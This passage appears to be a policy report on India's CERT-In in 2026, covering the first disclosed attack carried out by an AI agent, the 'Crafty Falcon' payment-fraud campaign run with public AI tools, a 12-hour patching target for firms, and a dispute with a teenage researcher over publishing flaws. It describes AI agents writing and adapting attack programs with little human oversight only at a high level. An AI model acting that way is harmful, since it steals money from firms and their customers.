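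*What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls this the first cyber incident disclosed by India in which an AI agent, rather than a human, carried out the attack. It describes the response as an early test of whether India and the United States can manage the risks of frontier AI together. CERT-In has no obvious way to supervise tests that a foreign company runs abroad, so it needs to cooperate with other governments or with the companies themselves.

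### Attacks on payment systems

CERT-In warned on 9 October about the misuse of the systems that financial companies use to send out money, and updated the warning in early November. The campaign had targeted lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In: AI Cyber Gang Targets Banks, Fintech Firms* (2026).

The agency called the campaign "Crafty Falcon" and said it had escalated significantly. The attackers used public AI tools that could write attack programs for a particular target, adjust them as the target's systems responded, and do much of this with little human involvement. They often struck at weekends and on holidays, when fewer people were watching. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reported that some victims had already taken corrective measures after the earlier warnings.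 In several cases the attackers returned to exploit weaknesses the victim had not fully fixed. The campaign closely resembles the criminal one in the October advisory, and the two probably overlap.

Later in November CERT-In widened the warning beyond finance. Unauthorised payments had also affected technology companies that support government-linked payments and platforms that pay suppliers and business partners. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) explains that attackers were increasingly changing the records or approvals that decide whether a payment goes through. The company's system then sends the money in the normal way, so the theft is hard to spot at first. Because the payment software is working correctly, protecting it is not enough, and the company also has to check that the instruction was genuine.

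### The 12-hour target and small firms

The November warnings strengthen the case for fast repairs, but they also show why a small firm would struggle to meet the 12-hour target. If attackers strike on a Saturday night, a large bank may have a team on duty, while a small business may have one IT person, who is at home. A hurried patch can also stop other software from working, and a small firm is unlikely to have a spare system to test it on first. The blueprint does not state whether the 12 hours begin when the flaw is published, when a patch is released, or when the firm finds the flaw in its own systems. For a firm without constant monitoring, these events might be days apart.

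CERT-In's 12-hour target covers only flaws that attackers already exploit in a firm's most important exposed systems, and it applies "where feasible". Disconnecting a system takes less skill than repairing it, though a shop that takes its only ordering system offline loses business. Automatic updates and outside security services, which CERT-In suggested in its April advisory, would remove much of the work. The agency has a separate set of 15 basic controls for small and medium-sized firms, which Bahl presented in the December interview as a structured way for them to improve.

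As a recommendation, the target is reasonable for large organisations and an aspiration for most small ones. It would become a problem if regulators, insurers or large customers began to treat it as a requirement. Khaitan & Co predicted that this would happen with the April advisory, and the blueprint's figures would be even easier to copy into a contract, since a large customer could write in "12 hours" and leave out "where feasible".

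### The dispute over publishing flaws

In August 2026, CERT-In came into conflict with Nisarga Adhikary, a 19-year-old security researcher. Earlier that year, he had found critical flaws in the online marking portal of the Central Board of Secondary Education, a national school examinations board, and reported them to the agency. According to *Who is Nisarga Adhikary?* (Amin, 2026), a cybersecurity centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur hired him as a threat intelligence engineer weeks after he disclosed the flaws.

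CERT-In asked the teenage researcher to hold off on publicising vulnerabilities while they were being fixed, but he refused and accused the agency of incompetence (Hindustan Times' *Cert-In asks teen researcher to hold off public vulnerability disclosures*, 30 August 2026). He then emailed CERT-In and other government recipients from an official government account, which pointed to another possible security lapse (Hindustan Times' *Told to stop posting flaws, teen hacker uses govt email ID*, 2026). In September the US Department of Justice added him to its hall of fame for researchers who report flaws, according to Pavithran's *Indian cybersecurity researcher who exposed CBSE, US defence flaws*.

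CERT-In's request was normal. Researchers commonly give a system's owner time to fix a flaw before they publish it, because publication also informs attackers. In the agency's view, an attacker with a capable AI model could turn a public description into a working attack within hours, which makes the request more urgent. But that view also justifies some of Adhikary's impatience. If attackers can find flaws that quickly by themselves, keeping a flaw secret protects a system for less time, and the people whose data it holds may not know that they are at risk. In May CERT-In had advised organisations to deal with critical, externally exposed flaws within a day, so a government body that takes much longer has a weak case for asking a researcher to wait.

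The usual compromise is a fixed deadline, after which the researcher may publish whether or not the owner has fixed the flaw. The email from a government account is harder to defend. It may have proved his point, but using an official account without permission goes further than describing a flaw, and it gave the agency a reason to treat him as a problem instead of a source of help.
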